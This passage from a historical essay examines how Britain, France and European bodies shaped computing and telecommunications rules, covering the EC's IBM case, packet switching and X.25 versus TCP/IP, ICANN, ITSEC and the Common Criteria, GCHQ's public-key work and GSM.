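American controls even raised questions about computers that never left Britain. In 1979 an MP asked whether ICL had obtained American authorisation for microcircuits in a computer for the UK Atomic Energy Authority. The minister replied that the US Commerce Department had now ruled this unnecessary (Hansard, 1979). In 1986 another MP asked what ministers had done about the American re-export licences that ICL's British exports had needed since 1982. According to Hansard (1986), officials had taken up the company's points with the Americans "as appropriate".

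By the early 1990s Britain had lost its place in the main negotiation over export rules. The United States and Japan settled the rules for supercomputers between them and only consulted the Europeans. *Swimming with the coelacanth* links this to the decline of British manufacturing, since ICL's largest machines had been comparable to IBM's around 1970. So technical capacity did help a country get a hearing, but in 1970 it had got Britain little more than that.

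### The European Commission and IBM

A company that made disks or processors for use with IBM's computers could not finish a product until it knew how the next IBM model would connect. IBM did not disclose changes to its interfaces until it shipped the new model to its first customer. American courts accepted this practice. Memorex sued IBM over disclosure and lost its appeal in 1980.

That December the European Commission, which enforces the European Community's competition law, sent IBM a 378-page statement of objections. By Vickers's account it drew on seven complaints, including ones from two American companies, Memorex and Amdahl (which made IBM-compatible processors). The Commission alleged that IBM dominated the market around System/370, the compatible successor to System/360. It accused IBM of abusing this position in ways that included withholding interface information and selling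 memory and basic software as part of its processors.

In its 960-page defence, IBM put its share at around 30 per cent of a much wider market, for data processing in general. It also argued that inventors need a period of grace before others can copy their inventions, and that early disclosure would shorten this period and discourage new work. To show that interfaces could reveal a whole design, IBM included drawings of the inside of a Rubik's Cube. This last argument had some merit, because a rival that knows exactly how the parts of a machine fit together has learned a good deal about how to build one.

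The American government dropped its own case against IBM in January 1982, after thirteen years. The European Commission continued with its case and had drafted a formal decision by the time IBM settled on 1 August 1984. IBM agreed to supply interface information for new System/370 hardware within 120 days of announcing it or when the product became generally available, whichever came first. It would supply information about software once the interfaces were reasonably stable. IBM would also explain how to connect other makers' systems to its networks, and would offer processors with almost no memory so customers could buy the memory elsewhere. It did not have to reveal the internal design of its products, and it could charge a reasonable royalty.

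If IBM announced a disk controller on 1 January and shipped it the following January, a competitor would now have the details by the beginning of May instead of having to wait the full year. That could be enough time to release a compatible product in the same season. In *IBM to help others*, a newspaper report from August 1984, IBM's chairman, John Opel, played this down, saying that the undertaking did not require IBM to make significant changes. He had an obvious reason to tell shareholders and customers so. According to the Los Angeles Times (1988), IBM could have given notice to end the arrangement from the start of 1989, but it agreed to extend it and avoided an uproar in Europe.

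The Commission achieved this without leading in any part of the technology. IBM had factories and thousands of customers in the Community that it could not sensibly abandon. The Commission could order it to change its practices there and fine it if it refused. IBM's competitors supplied much of the technical knowledge the case needed. The Commission also hoped to make European computer companies more competitive, but the settlement did less to achieve that. It helped any company, including American and Japanese ones, build products that attached to IBM's machines. IBM still designed the interfaces and could change them whenever it liked, as long as it told other companies in time.

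The settlement also came late. IBM had launched its personal computer in August 1981, the same month it submitted its defence, and had chosen Microsoft to provide the operating system. As personal computers spread, Microsoft gained control of the interfaces that mattered most to other companies. In 2004 the Commission decided that Microsoft had broken the law by withholding interface information from rivals. Both sides in that case cited the IBM undertaking in their own favour.

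## Why did Britain and France not come to govern the internet?

Britain and France had a better chance of setting the rules for computer networks than for mainframes. When engineers began planning networks in the mid-1960s, no company had thousands of customers committed to its network design, as IBM had with its computers. In each country a state monopoly ran the telephone lines, so nobody could build a national network without its help. Donald Davies, a British government scientist, was one of two people who independently invented packet switching, the technique the internet uses to move data. In France, Louis Pouzin's team was the first to build a network around the kind of packet the internet now carries.

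By the mid-1990s, though, most of the world was adopting protocols that American government contractors had developed. A protocol is an agreed set of formats and procedures that computers use to exchange data.

### How packet switching works

A telephone call reserves a line for as long as the call lasts. This suits speech, but someone typing at a computer terminal sends some text and then stops to think. *Data Communications at the National Physical Laboratory (1965-1975)* (Campbell-Kelly, 1988) reports that engineers in the 1960s commonly estimated such a session used only a few per cent of the line's capacity. Packet switching lets many users share the line.

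The sending computer cuts a message into short blocks, or packets, and adds a header to each giving its destination. It passes the packets to the nearest switch, a small computer that stores each one briefly, checks it for errors and sends it down the next line towards its destination. Other people's packets travel in between them on the same lines. The receiving computer puts the message back together.

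Telegraph offices already stored and forwarded whole messages, but with delays of minutes or hours, and Davies worried at first that his network would also be too slow. Short packets solve this problem. Suppose a message of a million bits has to cross five lines in a row, each carrying 1.5 million bits a second, the speed Davies had in mind. Sending it down one line takes two thirds of a second. If every switch waits for the whole message before forwarding it, delivery takes more than three seconds. If the sender cuts the message into a thousand packets, each switch can forward the first packet while the next is still arriving. All five lines then carry packets at the same time, and the whole message arrives in about 0.7 seconds.

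Networks can deal with lost packets in two ways. With a virtual circuit, the sender first asks the network to set up a call. The switches keep a record of the call, deliver its packets in order and resend any that go missing, so the network guarantees delivery. A datagram is a packet that travels independently, with its full address and no call. Switches try to forward it but may drop it when the lines are busy. If the second of three datagrams is lost, the receiving computer detects the gap and the sending computer, rather than a switch, resends the missing datagram.

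This technical choice also affected who would control the service. A telephone company that offers virtual circuits can sell guaranteed delivery and charge for calls much as it always has. With datagrams, it sells little more than transport, and the people who write software for the connected computers decide what else the service does. *Packet Switching*, a history that draws on the memories of engineers who ran the early British services, notes that datagrams fitted badly with how the operators charged.

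### Davies and the Post Office

Davies worked at the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), a government laboratory near London. In November 1965 he held a seminar there on time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer from separate terminals. He recalled in *Interview of Donald Davies* (Pelkey, 2010) that he worked out packet switching that week. Paul Baran, at the American defence research organisation RAND, had already described a similar system for a military network that could survive an attack. Davies learned of Baran's work only after lecturing on his own idea in March 1966.

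Davies was afraid that the Post Office, which ran Britain's telephones, would tell him to stop because communications research was its job. But about 120 people came to his lecture, around half from the Post Office, and they liked the idea. The difficulty came from its commercial managers, who could easily show that data would earn little for years compared with telephone calls, and who also had old exchanges to replace. Their caution made sense for a telephone business, but no other British organisation could build the network.

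In June 1966 Davies's *Proposal for a Digital Communication Network* called for an experimental system that would run for about five years as a prototype for a national one. NPL had no authority to build a network outside its own grounds, so his team built one for the laboratory and simulated larger ones. The merger that produced ICL in 1968 then led Plessey, one of ICL's shareholders, to stop making its own computers and cancel the model that NPL had chosen. The team bought an American Honeywell machine instead and had to design some of the missing equipment.

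The network was running by 1970, and by 1975 it carried 300,000 packets in a twelve-hour day for about 200 terminals. It was probably the first local area network in the modern sense, but Campbell-Kelly found no evidence that it directly influenced later ones such as Ethernet.

The US Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, opened a network called ARPANET in 1969 with four sites. By the end of 1973 it had more than thirty. Its manager, Larry Roberts, had adopted the term "packet switching" and parts of the design from NPL. But ARPA paid for the computers at many of the universities it wanted to connect, so it had a ready supply of users. Davies told Pelkey that NPL "had nothing like ARPA to act as our community". Britain's Ministry of Technology planned a smaller research network around 1969, which would have been built at the same time as ARPANET, but the network was never built.

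Late in 1970 Roberts offered to connect NPL to ARPANET. According to *Early Experiences with the ARPANET and INTERNET in the UK* (Kirstein, 1998), the offer came at the worst possible time because Britain was trying to join the European Community and ministers preferred European projects. Davies had to decline, and Peter Kirstein of University College London took up the offer instead. The Science Research Council rejected his proposal as too speculative. Britain's main computer manufacturer took nine months to reply that "one would gain more from a two week visit to the US". The Post Office finally paid for a line for one year, and Davies added £5,000, the most he could approve alone.

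The link carried its first data on 25 July 1973. It gave British researchers an early part in developing the internet, and Kirstein's laboratory helped test the first version of its main protocol in late 1974. But the Americans ran the programme. In the late 1970s a British agency asked Kirstein to stop working on the internet protocols and use only international standards. He refused, and later wrote that the project would have died if a government body had owned it.

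Meanwhile, the Post Office moved slowly. In 1968 Stanley Gill, a computing professor at Imperial College, had privately written two forecasts, which Campbell-Kelly compares with what happened. In the gloomier one, "along familiar lines", the Post Office would plan a network for 1975, delay it and end up buying American equipment. In 1973 the Post Office did announce an experimental service for 1975, which formally opened in 1977. Ferranti supplied the computers, and with the first software each switching unit failed about once every ninety minutes. For the commercial service that followed in 1981, the Post Office could consider only British bidders. Plessey won with equipment licensed from Telenet, an American company that had grown out of the ARPANET work.

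### Cyclades

France started later but went further with its design. Russell and Schafer's *In the Shadow of ARPANET and Internet* traces the French project to a 1969 visit to the United States organised by Maurice Allègre, head of the Plan Calcul's government office. In 1971 he brought together the likely users of a French network, most of whom doubted that it could connect different makes of computer. Allègre ignored their doubts and put the project, Cyclades, at the research institute IRIA. Pouzin later said he chose IRIA because it had the space.

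ARPANET's switches kept packets in order and checked delivery from one switch to the next. Pouzin's Cyclades left that work to the computers at either end, and its switches only forwarded packets. History of Computer Communications calls it "a pure datagram network". According to the Internet Hall of Fame, Davies had simulated something similar, but Pouzin was the first to make datagrams work in practice. Vint Cerf, one of the internet's two main designers, compares datagrams to postcards, which usually arrive but may get lost or come in the wrong order.

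Cerf and his colleague Bob Kahn needed this idea because ARPA also had radio and satellite networks and wanted to link them all. A message might cross an unreliable network, so the computers at the ends had to check it. Their 1974 design, the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), drew on Pouzin's work, according to IEEE Spectrum's *OSI*, a history by Andrew Russell. In 1978 ARPA's engineers split it into the Internet Protocol (IP), which carried datagrams, and TCP, which ran on the end computers and recovered lost data. The Computer History Museum's *Louis Pouzin* gives a slightly different account, in which ARPA first chose a design based on connections and added datagrams later. In either account, ARPA could use the French idea without asking because Pouzin's group had shared its work openly, and France gained no authority over the internet.

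Cyclades lost its funding between 1975 and 1978. The French telephone administration was developing its own network, Transpac, based on virtual circuits, and Pouzin attacked "national monopolies" at international conferences. Cyclades had also lost its patron in 1974, when the government abolished Allègre's office. *Mapping a French Internet Experience* (Paloque-Bergès, 2017) presents the government's choice of Transpac in 1978 as a way to make French telecommunications engineering internationally competitive. The administration then broke up Pouzin's team and hired him, which Davies thought partly "defused" him as a critic.

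### The success of X.25

The telephone administrations set their standards in a committee of the UN's telecommunications agency, known by its French initials, CCITT. Davies spoke there in late 1967 because the Post Office official chairing the meeting gave him ten or twenty minutes after lunch. His talk led the committee to set up a group to study data networks, but Davies attended as the Post Office's representative and had to support its policy.

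He described CCITT to Pelkey as a closed club in which members paid attention to people with a real commercial interest. When the British, French and Italians described their plans, the others ignored the Italians because they did not expect Italy to build anything. Research standing could get a speaker twenty minutes, but influence after that depended on the intention to buy equipment.

In 1975, an international group of researchers, including Cerf, Davies and Pouzin, agreed on a datagram protocol and submitted it to CCITT. The committee rejected it as risky and untested. Pouzin complained that its members accepted packet switching "as long as it looks just like circuit switching".

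In October 1976 CCITT approved X.25, a standard based on virtual circuits. British, French, Canadian and American representatives had prepared it in about two years, half the usual time. Davies gave most of the credit to the French engineers and to Roberts, who by then ran Telenet. *Packet Switching* gives the British Post Office more credit, since X.25 used several ideas from its experimental service, including its method of setting up calls.

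The X.25 standard was a success in rule-making. Transpac opened in December 1978 with low prices, and the French government made banks use it. It later carried Minitel, which put information terminals in French homes. Kirstein says that X.25 remained the basis of the main European data networks for fifteen to twenty years. The telephone administrations could require X.25 because they bought the switches and controlled the lines, while the designers of ALGOL had no large buyer to require their language. X.25 was adopted even though Davies and Pouzin, Europe's best-known network researchers, both thought its use of virtual circuits was a mistake.

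X.25's authority depended on customers having few other ways to send data. In the 1980s offices and universities installed local networks that ran at 10 million bits a second, while most X.25 services offered at most 64,000. Faster X.25 switches existed, but many people in the industry believed that the standard could not go any faster. Customers wanted to connect their local networks, and TCP/IP let them do this over whatever lines they could get. Davies thought the administrations might have kept this business with better networks and realistic prices. Instead they used their monopolies to obstruct private networks.

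### Why OSI lost to TCP/IP

The researchers who had lost at CCITT tried again at another standards body, ISO. In 1977 representatives of the British computer industry asked ISO to write rules that would let any make of computer communicate with any other. They wanted to weaken both IBM and the telephone monopolies. The result was Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), which divided the job into seven layers, from the cables at the bottom to applications such as e-mail at the top. Separate committees could work on each layer.

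Almost every government soon backed OSI. According to the Internet Hall of Fame's *Untold Internet* (2015), most governments actively opposed the internet, which they saw as a non-standard American technology. Even the US Commerce Department ordered federal agencies to buy OSI-compatible computers after August 1990. The US government had used its purchasing power this way to spread COBOL, but it failed to do the same for OSI.

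One reason was that TCP/IP came as free, working code. ARPA had paid for the University of California at Berkeley to add it to the university's version of Unix, which many computer scientists used. A university could load the software and connect. Marc Levilion, an engineer at IBM France, described the appeal of TCP/IP as "something that's free, available, you just have to load it". For OSI, a company had to buy the standards from ISO on paper and then write the programs. COBOL compilers had soon appeared, but an office that needed a network in 1988 had far fewer products to choose from for OSI than for TCP/IP.

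American research funding also let Cerf and Kahn develop TCP/IP within a small group of contractors, without having to satisfy rival companies or earn money from customers. On 1 January 1983 ARPA stopped supporting ARPANET's old protocol, so its contractors had to switch to TCP/IP to stay connected. From the mid-1980s the US National Science Foundation paid for a national academic network that also used TCP/IP.

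The resulting installed base probably mattered more than the quality of either design. In *OSI*, a comment on Russell's history, the early internet engineer Chiappa (2013) argues that Russell pays too much attention to the standards process and too little to this head start. The advantage of size grows quickly in a network, since a thousand computers can form about a hundred times as many pairs as a hundred can.

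OSI's committees worked slowly, which gave TCP/IP time to build this lead. Telephone engineers wanted virtual circuits and computer engineers wanted datagrams, so OSI included both and became more complicated. IBM's representatives steered the disputes to suit their company. ISO published the overall model in 1984, but individual standards took years longer. In 1989 Brian Carpenter, a supporter of OSI, gave a talk called "Is OSI Too Late?" and received a standing ovation. A committee had finished X.25 quickly because most of the people who wrote it were about to build networks and needed it soon. OSI was open to anyone with an interest, including companies that gained from delay.

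An OSI protocol nearly became part of the internet in 1992, when the internet was running short of addresses and some of its leaders favoured using it to replace the existing protocol. Engineers revolted at a meeting that July. Russell attributes this to the internet community's bias against OSI, but Crocker (2013), in *OSI*, calls that a gross mischaracterisation. Crocker, who was on the internet engineers' steering group, thought the protocol had a reasonable chance until the leaders chose it too early and angered everyone else. If he is right, a formal standards body could still have shaped the internet's rules at that point, provided the engineers who ran the network agreed.

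### The Coloured Books

In the late 1970s and early 1980s, British universities and their partners wrote their own protocols rather than wait for OSI. These were known as the Coloured Books, after their covers. The Blue Book dealt with file transfer, the Yellow Book with transporting data and the Grey Book with e-mail. The protocols ran over X.25 on JANET, the national academic network. They were meant to be temporary, but they worked well and connected many makes of computer. Bennett (1980) reports that one version of the Blue Book was available even on ARPANET from mid-1979.

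Kirstein's group tried to keep the British rules close to the American ones. The Grey Book was almost identical to the internet's mail standard, except that British addresses put their parts in the opposite order. Cambridge was "uk.ac.cam" on JANET and "cam.ac.uk" on the internet, so gateways, the computers that translate between networks, had to convert between the two.

The official plan was to replace the Coloured Books with OSI. But user pressure to join the American network became impossible to resist, according to UEA's *Communications Network*, a history of networking at the University of East Anglia. JANET began a trial internet service in early 1991. According to the online encyclopedia WordDisk, internet traffic passed X.25 traffic within eight months, and JANET closed its X.25 service in August 1997.

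A November 1991 note, reproduced in the University of Cambridge's *Progress* (2014), illustrates the change. The computing service had just connected the university's astronomers to the internet and suggested that the most valuable result might be fetching files directly from the United States. But under a national rule, sending internet-style e-mail over JANET was still "absolutely forbidden". The writer expected this ban to loosen soon, and a general move to OSI's mail standard in the longer term.

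### Would more money have changed the outcome?

The French engineering school École Polytechnique claims in *Louis Pouzin, At the early stages of Internet* that Pouzin might have invented the internet if Cyclades had not lost its state support. The claim has some merit. Pouzin had the right basic design by the early 1970s, and in 1975 he and Cerf still agreed on a common protocol. France then stopped funding Cyclades, while ARPA paid for several more years of development.

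France had money for networks, but spent it on Transpac, the network that the telephone administration wanted. Pouzin's network, Cyclades, used that administration's lines. More research money would have kept Pouzin's team together, but it would not have given the team the right to sell a service or connect private customers. He would also have needed users abroad. European governments did fund a joint research network, the European Informatics Network, but Interstices' *L’Europe des réseaux dans les années 1970, entre coopérations et rivalités* describes how national rivalries continued inside such projects. Kirstein adds that the European networks had few computers and no long-term funding.

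Britain's Coloured Book protocols had public support, working software and a national community of users, but British academics still gave them up once they wanted to reach the much larger number of computers on American networks. To prevent this, European governments would probably have had to agree on one protocol by about 1980, give the software away and let universities in every country connect freely. Doing so would have required them to spend money and overrule their own telephone monopolies.

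With steady funding, Britain and France might well have kept a larger role in designing the protocols, but it seems much less likely that funding alone would have let them govern the result. Rutter (2005), in *From Diversity to Convergence*, warns against histories that treat every early network as a step towards the internet. In the 1970s French officials wanted a reliable national service and a stronger telecommunications industry, and the Transpac network gave them both.

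### The Web moves to MIT

The World Wide Web began in Europe too. Tim Berners-Lee, a British computer scientist, proposed it in 1989 at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, and announced its public release in 1991. In April 1993 CERN put the basic software in the public domain, so anyone could use or change it without paying. The University of Minnesota had recently decided to charge some users of Gopher, a rival system, and this drove many of them away. CERN's decision probably helped the Web to spread, but it also meant that CERN could not control who used the software by withholding a licence.

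By 1994 companies were adding their own features to the Web, and Berners-Lee wanted a body to keep it compatible. He moved to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and founded the World Wide Web Consortium there that October, with support from ARPA and the European Commission. CERN was supposed to be the European host, but that December its member states approved the Large Hadron Collider, a new particle accelerator, and CERN decided to concentrate on physics. Inria, the former IRIA, took its place in 1995.

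CERN gave up the role because running the Web was not its job, much as running a national network had not been NPL's. Europe still had a share in the consortium through Inria, and European engineers helped to write its standards. But the consortium could only recommend standards, and Netscape and Microsoft, the American companies that made the leading browsers, decided which ones most people could use.

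### Names and numbers

Protocols can be free for anyone to use, but somebody has to make sure that no two computers have the same internet address and that each name leads to the right place. The root, a short list at the top of the naming system, records who runs ".uk", ".fr", ".com" and the other endings. For many years Jon Postel kept these records under contracts with the American government. After the government stopped his plan for an international body, the Commerce Department arranged for a new non-profit company in California, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), to take over in 1998. The department kept the right to approve every change to the root, while other governments got seats on an advisory committee.

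Public money did give the United States authority, because the government had paid for the office that kept the records and its contracts let it decide who would run that office next. A better-funded Cyclades would have given France the same power only if other countries' networks had come to depend on a register in Paris.

Many governments objected to the American role, and the dispute reached its peak in the months before a UN summit in Tunis in November 2005. China, Brazil, Iran and other countries wanted governments to oversee names and numbers together. In June the United States announced that it would keep control of the root. In September Britain, which held the European Union's presidency and spoke for it, surprised Washington by proposing a new arrangement in which governments would agree on the principles. Condoleezza Rice, the American secretary of state, wrote to the British foreign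 secretary, Jack Straw, asking the Europeans to reconsider.

The summit left ICANN in place. Governments agreed in the final text that they should all have an equal role in international internet governance, and the summit created an annual Internet Governance Forum that could discuss problems but not make decisions about them. The Europeans had a reasonable argument but little leverage. They could have set up a separate root, but the same domain name might then have led to different places in different countries, and their own citizens would have suffered first.

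Pressure on Washington grew in 2013, after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance. In March 2014 the Commerce Department offered to give up its role, on condition that no government or intergovernmental body replaced it. That year, France objected to the new domain endings ".wine" and ".vin" because sellers could use them to exploit the names of protected wine regions. Its seat on the advisory committee gave it little influence. The committee could not agree, and ICANN went ahead with the endings. Wine producers later protected some of their names through a private agreement with the company that ran them.

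Four American states sued to keep the Commerce Department's oversight of ICANN, but a federal judge in Texas refused to intervene, and the department's contract with ICANN expired on 1 October 2016. ICANN remained a California company, subject to American courts. Governments can still advise it through a committee, and its board needs a 60 per cent vote to reject advice that they all support. Britain and France have the same formal say on the committee as more than 170 other members.

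## When have states or technical agencies shaped the rules without leading the industry?

European governments and their technical agencies shaped some of the rules that computer and telephone companies now follow in much of the world. The telephone administrations were able to shape X.25 because they bought the switches, and the European Commission obtained IBM's 1984 undertaking because IBM could not sensibly leave the European market. European rules on security certification, mobile telephony and data protection spread further, well beyond Europe. But British government mathematicians, who were the first to invent public-key cryptography, had no influence on the public standards for it.

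### Four countries write one set of security criteria

A ministry that buys a computer for secret files usually lacks the skill to check the manufacturer's claim that it is secure. In August 1983 the US Defense Department published the Orange Book, a set of criteria for testing such products, and a centre at the National Security Agency (NSA) evaluated products against it. The Orange Book had seven classes, from D (lowest) to A1 (highest), and each combined a list of security features with a standard of proof.

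Steven Lipner, who had reviewed drafts of the Orange Book, recalls in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015) that the centre evaluated only American companies' products, and that other countries responded by setting up their own schemes. In Britain, the security arm of GCHQ issued criteria for government use, and the Department of Trade and Industry issued another set for commercial products. Germany published its criteria in 1989, while France was still writing a "Blue-White-Red Book".

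These three countries and the Netherlands then merged their work into the *Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria*, or ITSEC. They circulated a first version in 1990 and issued one for practical use in June 1991 (Department of Trade and Industry, 1991). The four governments said they merged their work because they could build on one another's experience, industry did not want different criteria in each country, and the basic ideas were the same everywhere. They also hoped for mutual recognition, with each country accepting the others' test results.

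ITSEC separated what a product does from how confident a buyer can be that it does it. The Orange Book's classes reflected the Defense Department's main worry, leaks of classified information, but a bank might care more about someone altering its records. Under ITSEC, the sponsor of an evaluation, usually the manufacturer, wrote a "security target" that listed the threats and the functions meant to counter them. An independent evaluator rated confidence in the correctness of those functions from E1 to E6, with E0 for a failure, and rated the product's resistance to direct attack as basic, medium or high. A bank and an army could therefore use the same scale for products with different features.

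The Europeans took care to stay compatible with the American system. Five of ITSEC's ten ready-made lists of security functions closely matched those in the Orange Book.

### From ITSEC to the Common Criteria

By the early 1990s a company that sold on both sides of the Atlantic had to pay for two evaluations, one by the NSA's centre and one in Europe, so American manufacturers had their own reason to want a single standard. At a 1993 workshop, officials from the NSA and NIST, the American standards laboratory, announced that they would write a common standard with the Canadians and Europeans. The *Information Technology Security Workshop Proceedings* name the six members of the editorial board: two Americans, a Canadian, and one each from France, Britain and Germany. Four of the six seats went to countries with no computer manufacturer close to IBM's size.

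The board produced the Common Criteria, which replaced the Orange Book and ITSEC. The new criteria kept ITSEC's central idea, that the manufacturer states what its product should do and an evaluator checks the claim. The Americans contributed the "protection profile", a standard list of requirements that buyers can write for one type of product, such as firewalls. In 1998 Canada, France, Germany, Britain and the United States agreed to recognise one another's certificates, and more countries soon joined.

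The European agencies had expertise, but they also had leverage over American companies, which had to satisfy European evaluators to sell secure systems to European governments. The extra cost was small compared with the whole computer market, but it was enough to make a common standard attractive. The American government then gave that standard much of its force. From July 2002, its agencies could buy commercial security products for national-security systems only if the products had passed an approved evaluation, so American purchasing spread a method that Europeans had helped to design.

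### How a product gets its certificate

Suppose a company called Norvik makes a firewall and wants to sell it to several governments. It writes a security target and chooses a testing laboratory that a national accreditation body has already inspected for competence. Norvik negotiates and pays the laboratory's fee. The laboratory reads the design documents, checks Norvik's own test results, repeats some tests and looks for weaknesses. It sends a report to a certification body, traditionally part of the government, which reviews the work and issues the certificate. A ministry in another member country can then accept the certificate without testing the firewall again.

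The ITSEC text compared the evaluator to an external financial auditor, who works closely with a company and uses its records but must stay independent. At most levels, the evaluator ran new tests only to audit or supplement the manufacturer's results.

The certificate means only that the product met the claims in its security target. The American committee that required evaluated products warned that this does not mean the product is secure. If Norvik's target leaves out remote administration, the firewall can pass with a serious flaw in that feature. The Common Criteria has seven assurance levels. At higher levels, evaluators examine the claims more rigorously, but the claims may still be modest.

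Recognition has also become narrower. Members originally accepted one another's certificates up to the fourth level. Since a new agreement in 2014, they have accepted them only up to the second level, or where the product follows a profile that the members' experts wrote together. A government that worries about a foreign laboratory's competence or loyalties can still insist on examining the most sensitive products itself.

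### Paperwork and security

Many of the companies that paid for these evaluations, and some security experts, thought them a waste of money. In Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007), Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security research and training body, complained that evaluators were "testing the paperwork". Of 186 products on an American list, 181 had certificates at the four lowest levels. At those levels, according to Route Fifty, evaluators examined the documents and development process but not the software. An evaluation could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and take so long that buyers had to choose between an old version with a certificate and a new one without.

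Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, objected more to the secrecy of the evidence. Manufacturers kept their code confidential, so a second laboratory could not reproduce the first one's result. Shapiro said that some manufacturers went to another laboratory when the first would not give them what they wanted. *How Certification Systems Fail* (2012), by Murdoch, Bond and Anderson of Cambridge, describes the same conflict of interest. The manufacturer chooses and pays the laboratory, and laboratories with high standards complain that they lose business. A government body can withdraw a laboratory's licence, but Murdoch, Bond and Anderson knew of no case where one had.

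They also found that Britain's banking trade body was approving card terminals as "Common Criteria evaluated" although no government body had certified them. GCHQ had helped to write the standard and was responsible for the scheme in Britain, but it appeared uninterested in policing the use of the name.

There was some evidence that the scheme helped. GAO's *Information Assurance* (2006), an audit for the US Congress, reported that officials estimated each evaluation led to two or three fixes on average. Six of the seven manufacturers the auditors visited thought evaluations had improved how they developed products. Of 18 federal agencies that had bought evaluated products, 15 saw some benefit, and 11 of those said the list of products helped them decide what to buy. But a manufacturer could remove a faulty feature from the evaluation instead of fixing it. The programme had never collected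 figures on the flaws, partly because the laboratories had signed confidentiality agreements with their customers, so nobody could measure how much evaluations had improved security.

Audrey Dale, the NSA official who ran the American scheme, answered the complaints about delay by noting that only the changes in a new release needed evaluation. In *The Common Criteria*, Jackson (2007) borrowed Churchill's remark about democracy, calling the Common Criteria the worst evaluation scheme "except for all others that have been tried". The network equipment company Cisco argued for reform because it expected the alternative to be a patchwork of national rules. Cisco's argument seems the best defence of the scheme, because a company that must test its product anyway would rather do it once, even if the test is mediocre.

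Lipner is more critical, noting that when independent researchers began finding flaws in commercial products in the late 1990s, evaluated products did no better than others. In 2014 those running the American scheme concluded that broad evaluations of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify their cost, and replaced them with fixed tests of particular features. The European agencies had shaped an international rule, but it improved security much less than they had hoped.

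According to the NCSC's *Common Criteria*, GCHQ's cyber security centre stopped issuing certificates on 1 October 2019 because demand was limited and evaluating single products mattered less than it used to. Britain still accepts other members' certificates and helps to write the profiles. The EU has instead put the system into law through a 2024 European Commission regulation, which builds on an older recognition agreement among European states. According to *302 CCRA-certificate approval* (2025), from Sweden's certification body CSEC, national bodies could issue no new certificates of their own after 27 February 2026. Private bodies now issue certificates under the EU scheme, and a government agency must approve any that carry the international mark. The sec-certs database's *Common Criteria* already lists French products with the new certificates.

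### The invention that GCHQ kept secret

Before the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, often by courier. This was slow and expensive for an army with thousands of radios. In 1970 James Ellis, who worked at GCHQ, argued that sender and receiver might not need to share a secret beforehand. Clifford Cocks, who had just joined the agency, found a practical method in 1973, according to Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*. Their colleague Malcolm Williamson found another in 1974.

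Williamson's method lets two parties agree on a key over a line that anyone can tap. Suppose an embassy and its ministry openly agree on the numbers 2 and 11. The embassy secretly picks 3, raises 2 to that power, and sends the remainder after dividing by 11, which is 8. The ministry secretly picks 4, raises 2 to that power to get 16, and sends the remainder, 5. The embassy then raises 5 to its secret power, 3, and gets 125, which leaves a remainder of 4. The ministry raises 8 to its secret power, 4, and gets 4,096, which also leaves 4. Both now have the key, 4, but an eavesdropper has seen only 2, 11, 8 and 5. Anyone could work out the secret powers from numbers this small, but no published method lets an ordinary computer do so in a practical time when the numbers are hundreds of digits long.

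In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the same method without knowing of Williamson's work. Three researchers at MIT soon published RSA, a method close to the one Cocks had found. Americans patented both methods, and a company set up by RSA's inventors sold licences. When Netscape added secure connections to its web browser in the 1990s, it used RSA.

GCHQ had some good reasons for silence. Its job included reading other countries' messages, which would become harder if everyone had strong encryption, and the computers of 1973 were slow at this kind of arithmetic. But GCHQ itself was slow to use the discovery. The American work was already public by December 1977, when Ellis wrote in a paper, quoted on Cryptography Stack Exchange, that the technique was only then "being considered for possible applications".

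On 16 December 1997, GCHQ disclosed that it had discovered public-key encryption first (Schneier 1998, *Crypto-Gram*). Ellis had died three weeks earlier. Diffie accepted that the British had made the discovery in parallel, according to *Going to war over prime numbers* in Times Higher Education. Ellis had once told him that "you people made much more of it than we did" (*So who invented public key encryption?*, 2019).

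Publishing their work would have made Cocks and Williamson the obvious people to consult when committees and companies chose encryption methods. It might also have drawn British firms into the business early. Publication alone would probably not have given Britain control over those choices, since Louis Pouzin's published work on datagrams had given France no authority over the internet.

GCHQ's security arm published criteria, joined a committee with other governments and helped to shape ITSEC. But GCHQ kept a far more important invention secret and had no say in how companies used it. The cases differ in other ways, including that governments were ready to buy products approved under ITSEC, but a lack of expertise can't explain why GCHQ had influence in only one of them.

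### Why operators ordered GSM before it existed

In the mid-1980s a car phone from Stockholm did not work in London or Paris, because European countries had chosen incompatible analogue systems. In 1982 the European Conference of Postal and Telecommunications Administrations had set up a committee, the Groupe Spécial Mobile, to design a single digital system. Engineers compared eight prototype radio systems in Paris in 1986. France and West Germany at first backed a different design from most other countries, and ministers from the four largest countries settled the dispute in May 1987.

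Agreement on a design did not guarantee that anyone would build it. Manufacturers would not want to spend heavily on chips and phones for networks that nobody had ordered, and operators would not want to order networks that had no phones. In September 1987, operators from 13 countries addressed this by signing a memorandum in Copenhagen, promising to buy GSM equipment and open commercial services in 1991. Manufacturers could then expect orders from many countries at about the same time. The European Community also passed a directive reserving the same radio frequencies for the new system in every member state.

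The computer networking standard OSI had lacked this kind of coordination. GSM's engineers had customers waiting and a deadline.

They still nearly missed the deadline. A Finnish operator opened the first commercial network in July 1991, but phones were scarce because each model had to pass common approval tests and the test equipment was late. Regulators agreed on simpler interim tests in 1992, and sales then grew quickly. An Australian operator joined the memorandum in 1993, and by 2006 GSM networks around the world had about two billion customers.

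GSM is a weaker example of influence without industrial leadership than ITSEC, because Ericsson and Nokia were already strong in mobile telephony, thanks partly to the earlier Nordic network, and were well placed to profit from the new standard. Britain and France, however, shaped GSM without having a company in the same position. Motorola, an American company that led the world in mobile phones, could not impose its own design in Europe, but it held many patents that every GSM manufacturer needed. It preferred to exchange these patents with a few other large companies. This made it harder for newcomers to enter the market, because they could not necessarily afford to use the specifications, even though these were public.

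The United States also unintentionally helped GSM. In the 1990s, its regulator let operators choose their own digital systems, and they chose several. This divided the American market, while a manufacturer could sell one GSM design across Europe and many other countries.

### Data protection before the EU

A government can pass a privacy law without having a computer industry. In 1970 the West German state of Hesse passed what scholars generally count as the first data protection law. It covered only the files of the state's public authorities and created an independent commissioner to oversee them. Sweden passed the first national law in 1973. It required anyone who kept a computer register of people there to get a licence from a new Data Inspection Board, and to get permission before sending the data abroad.

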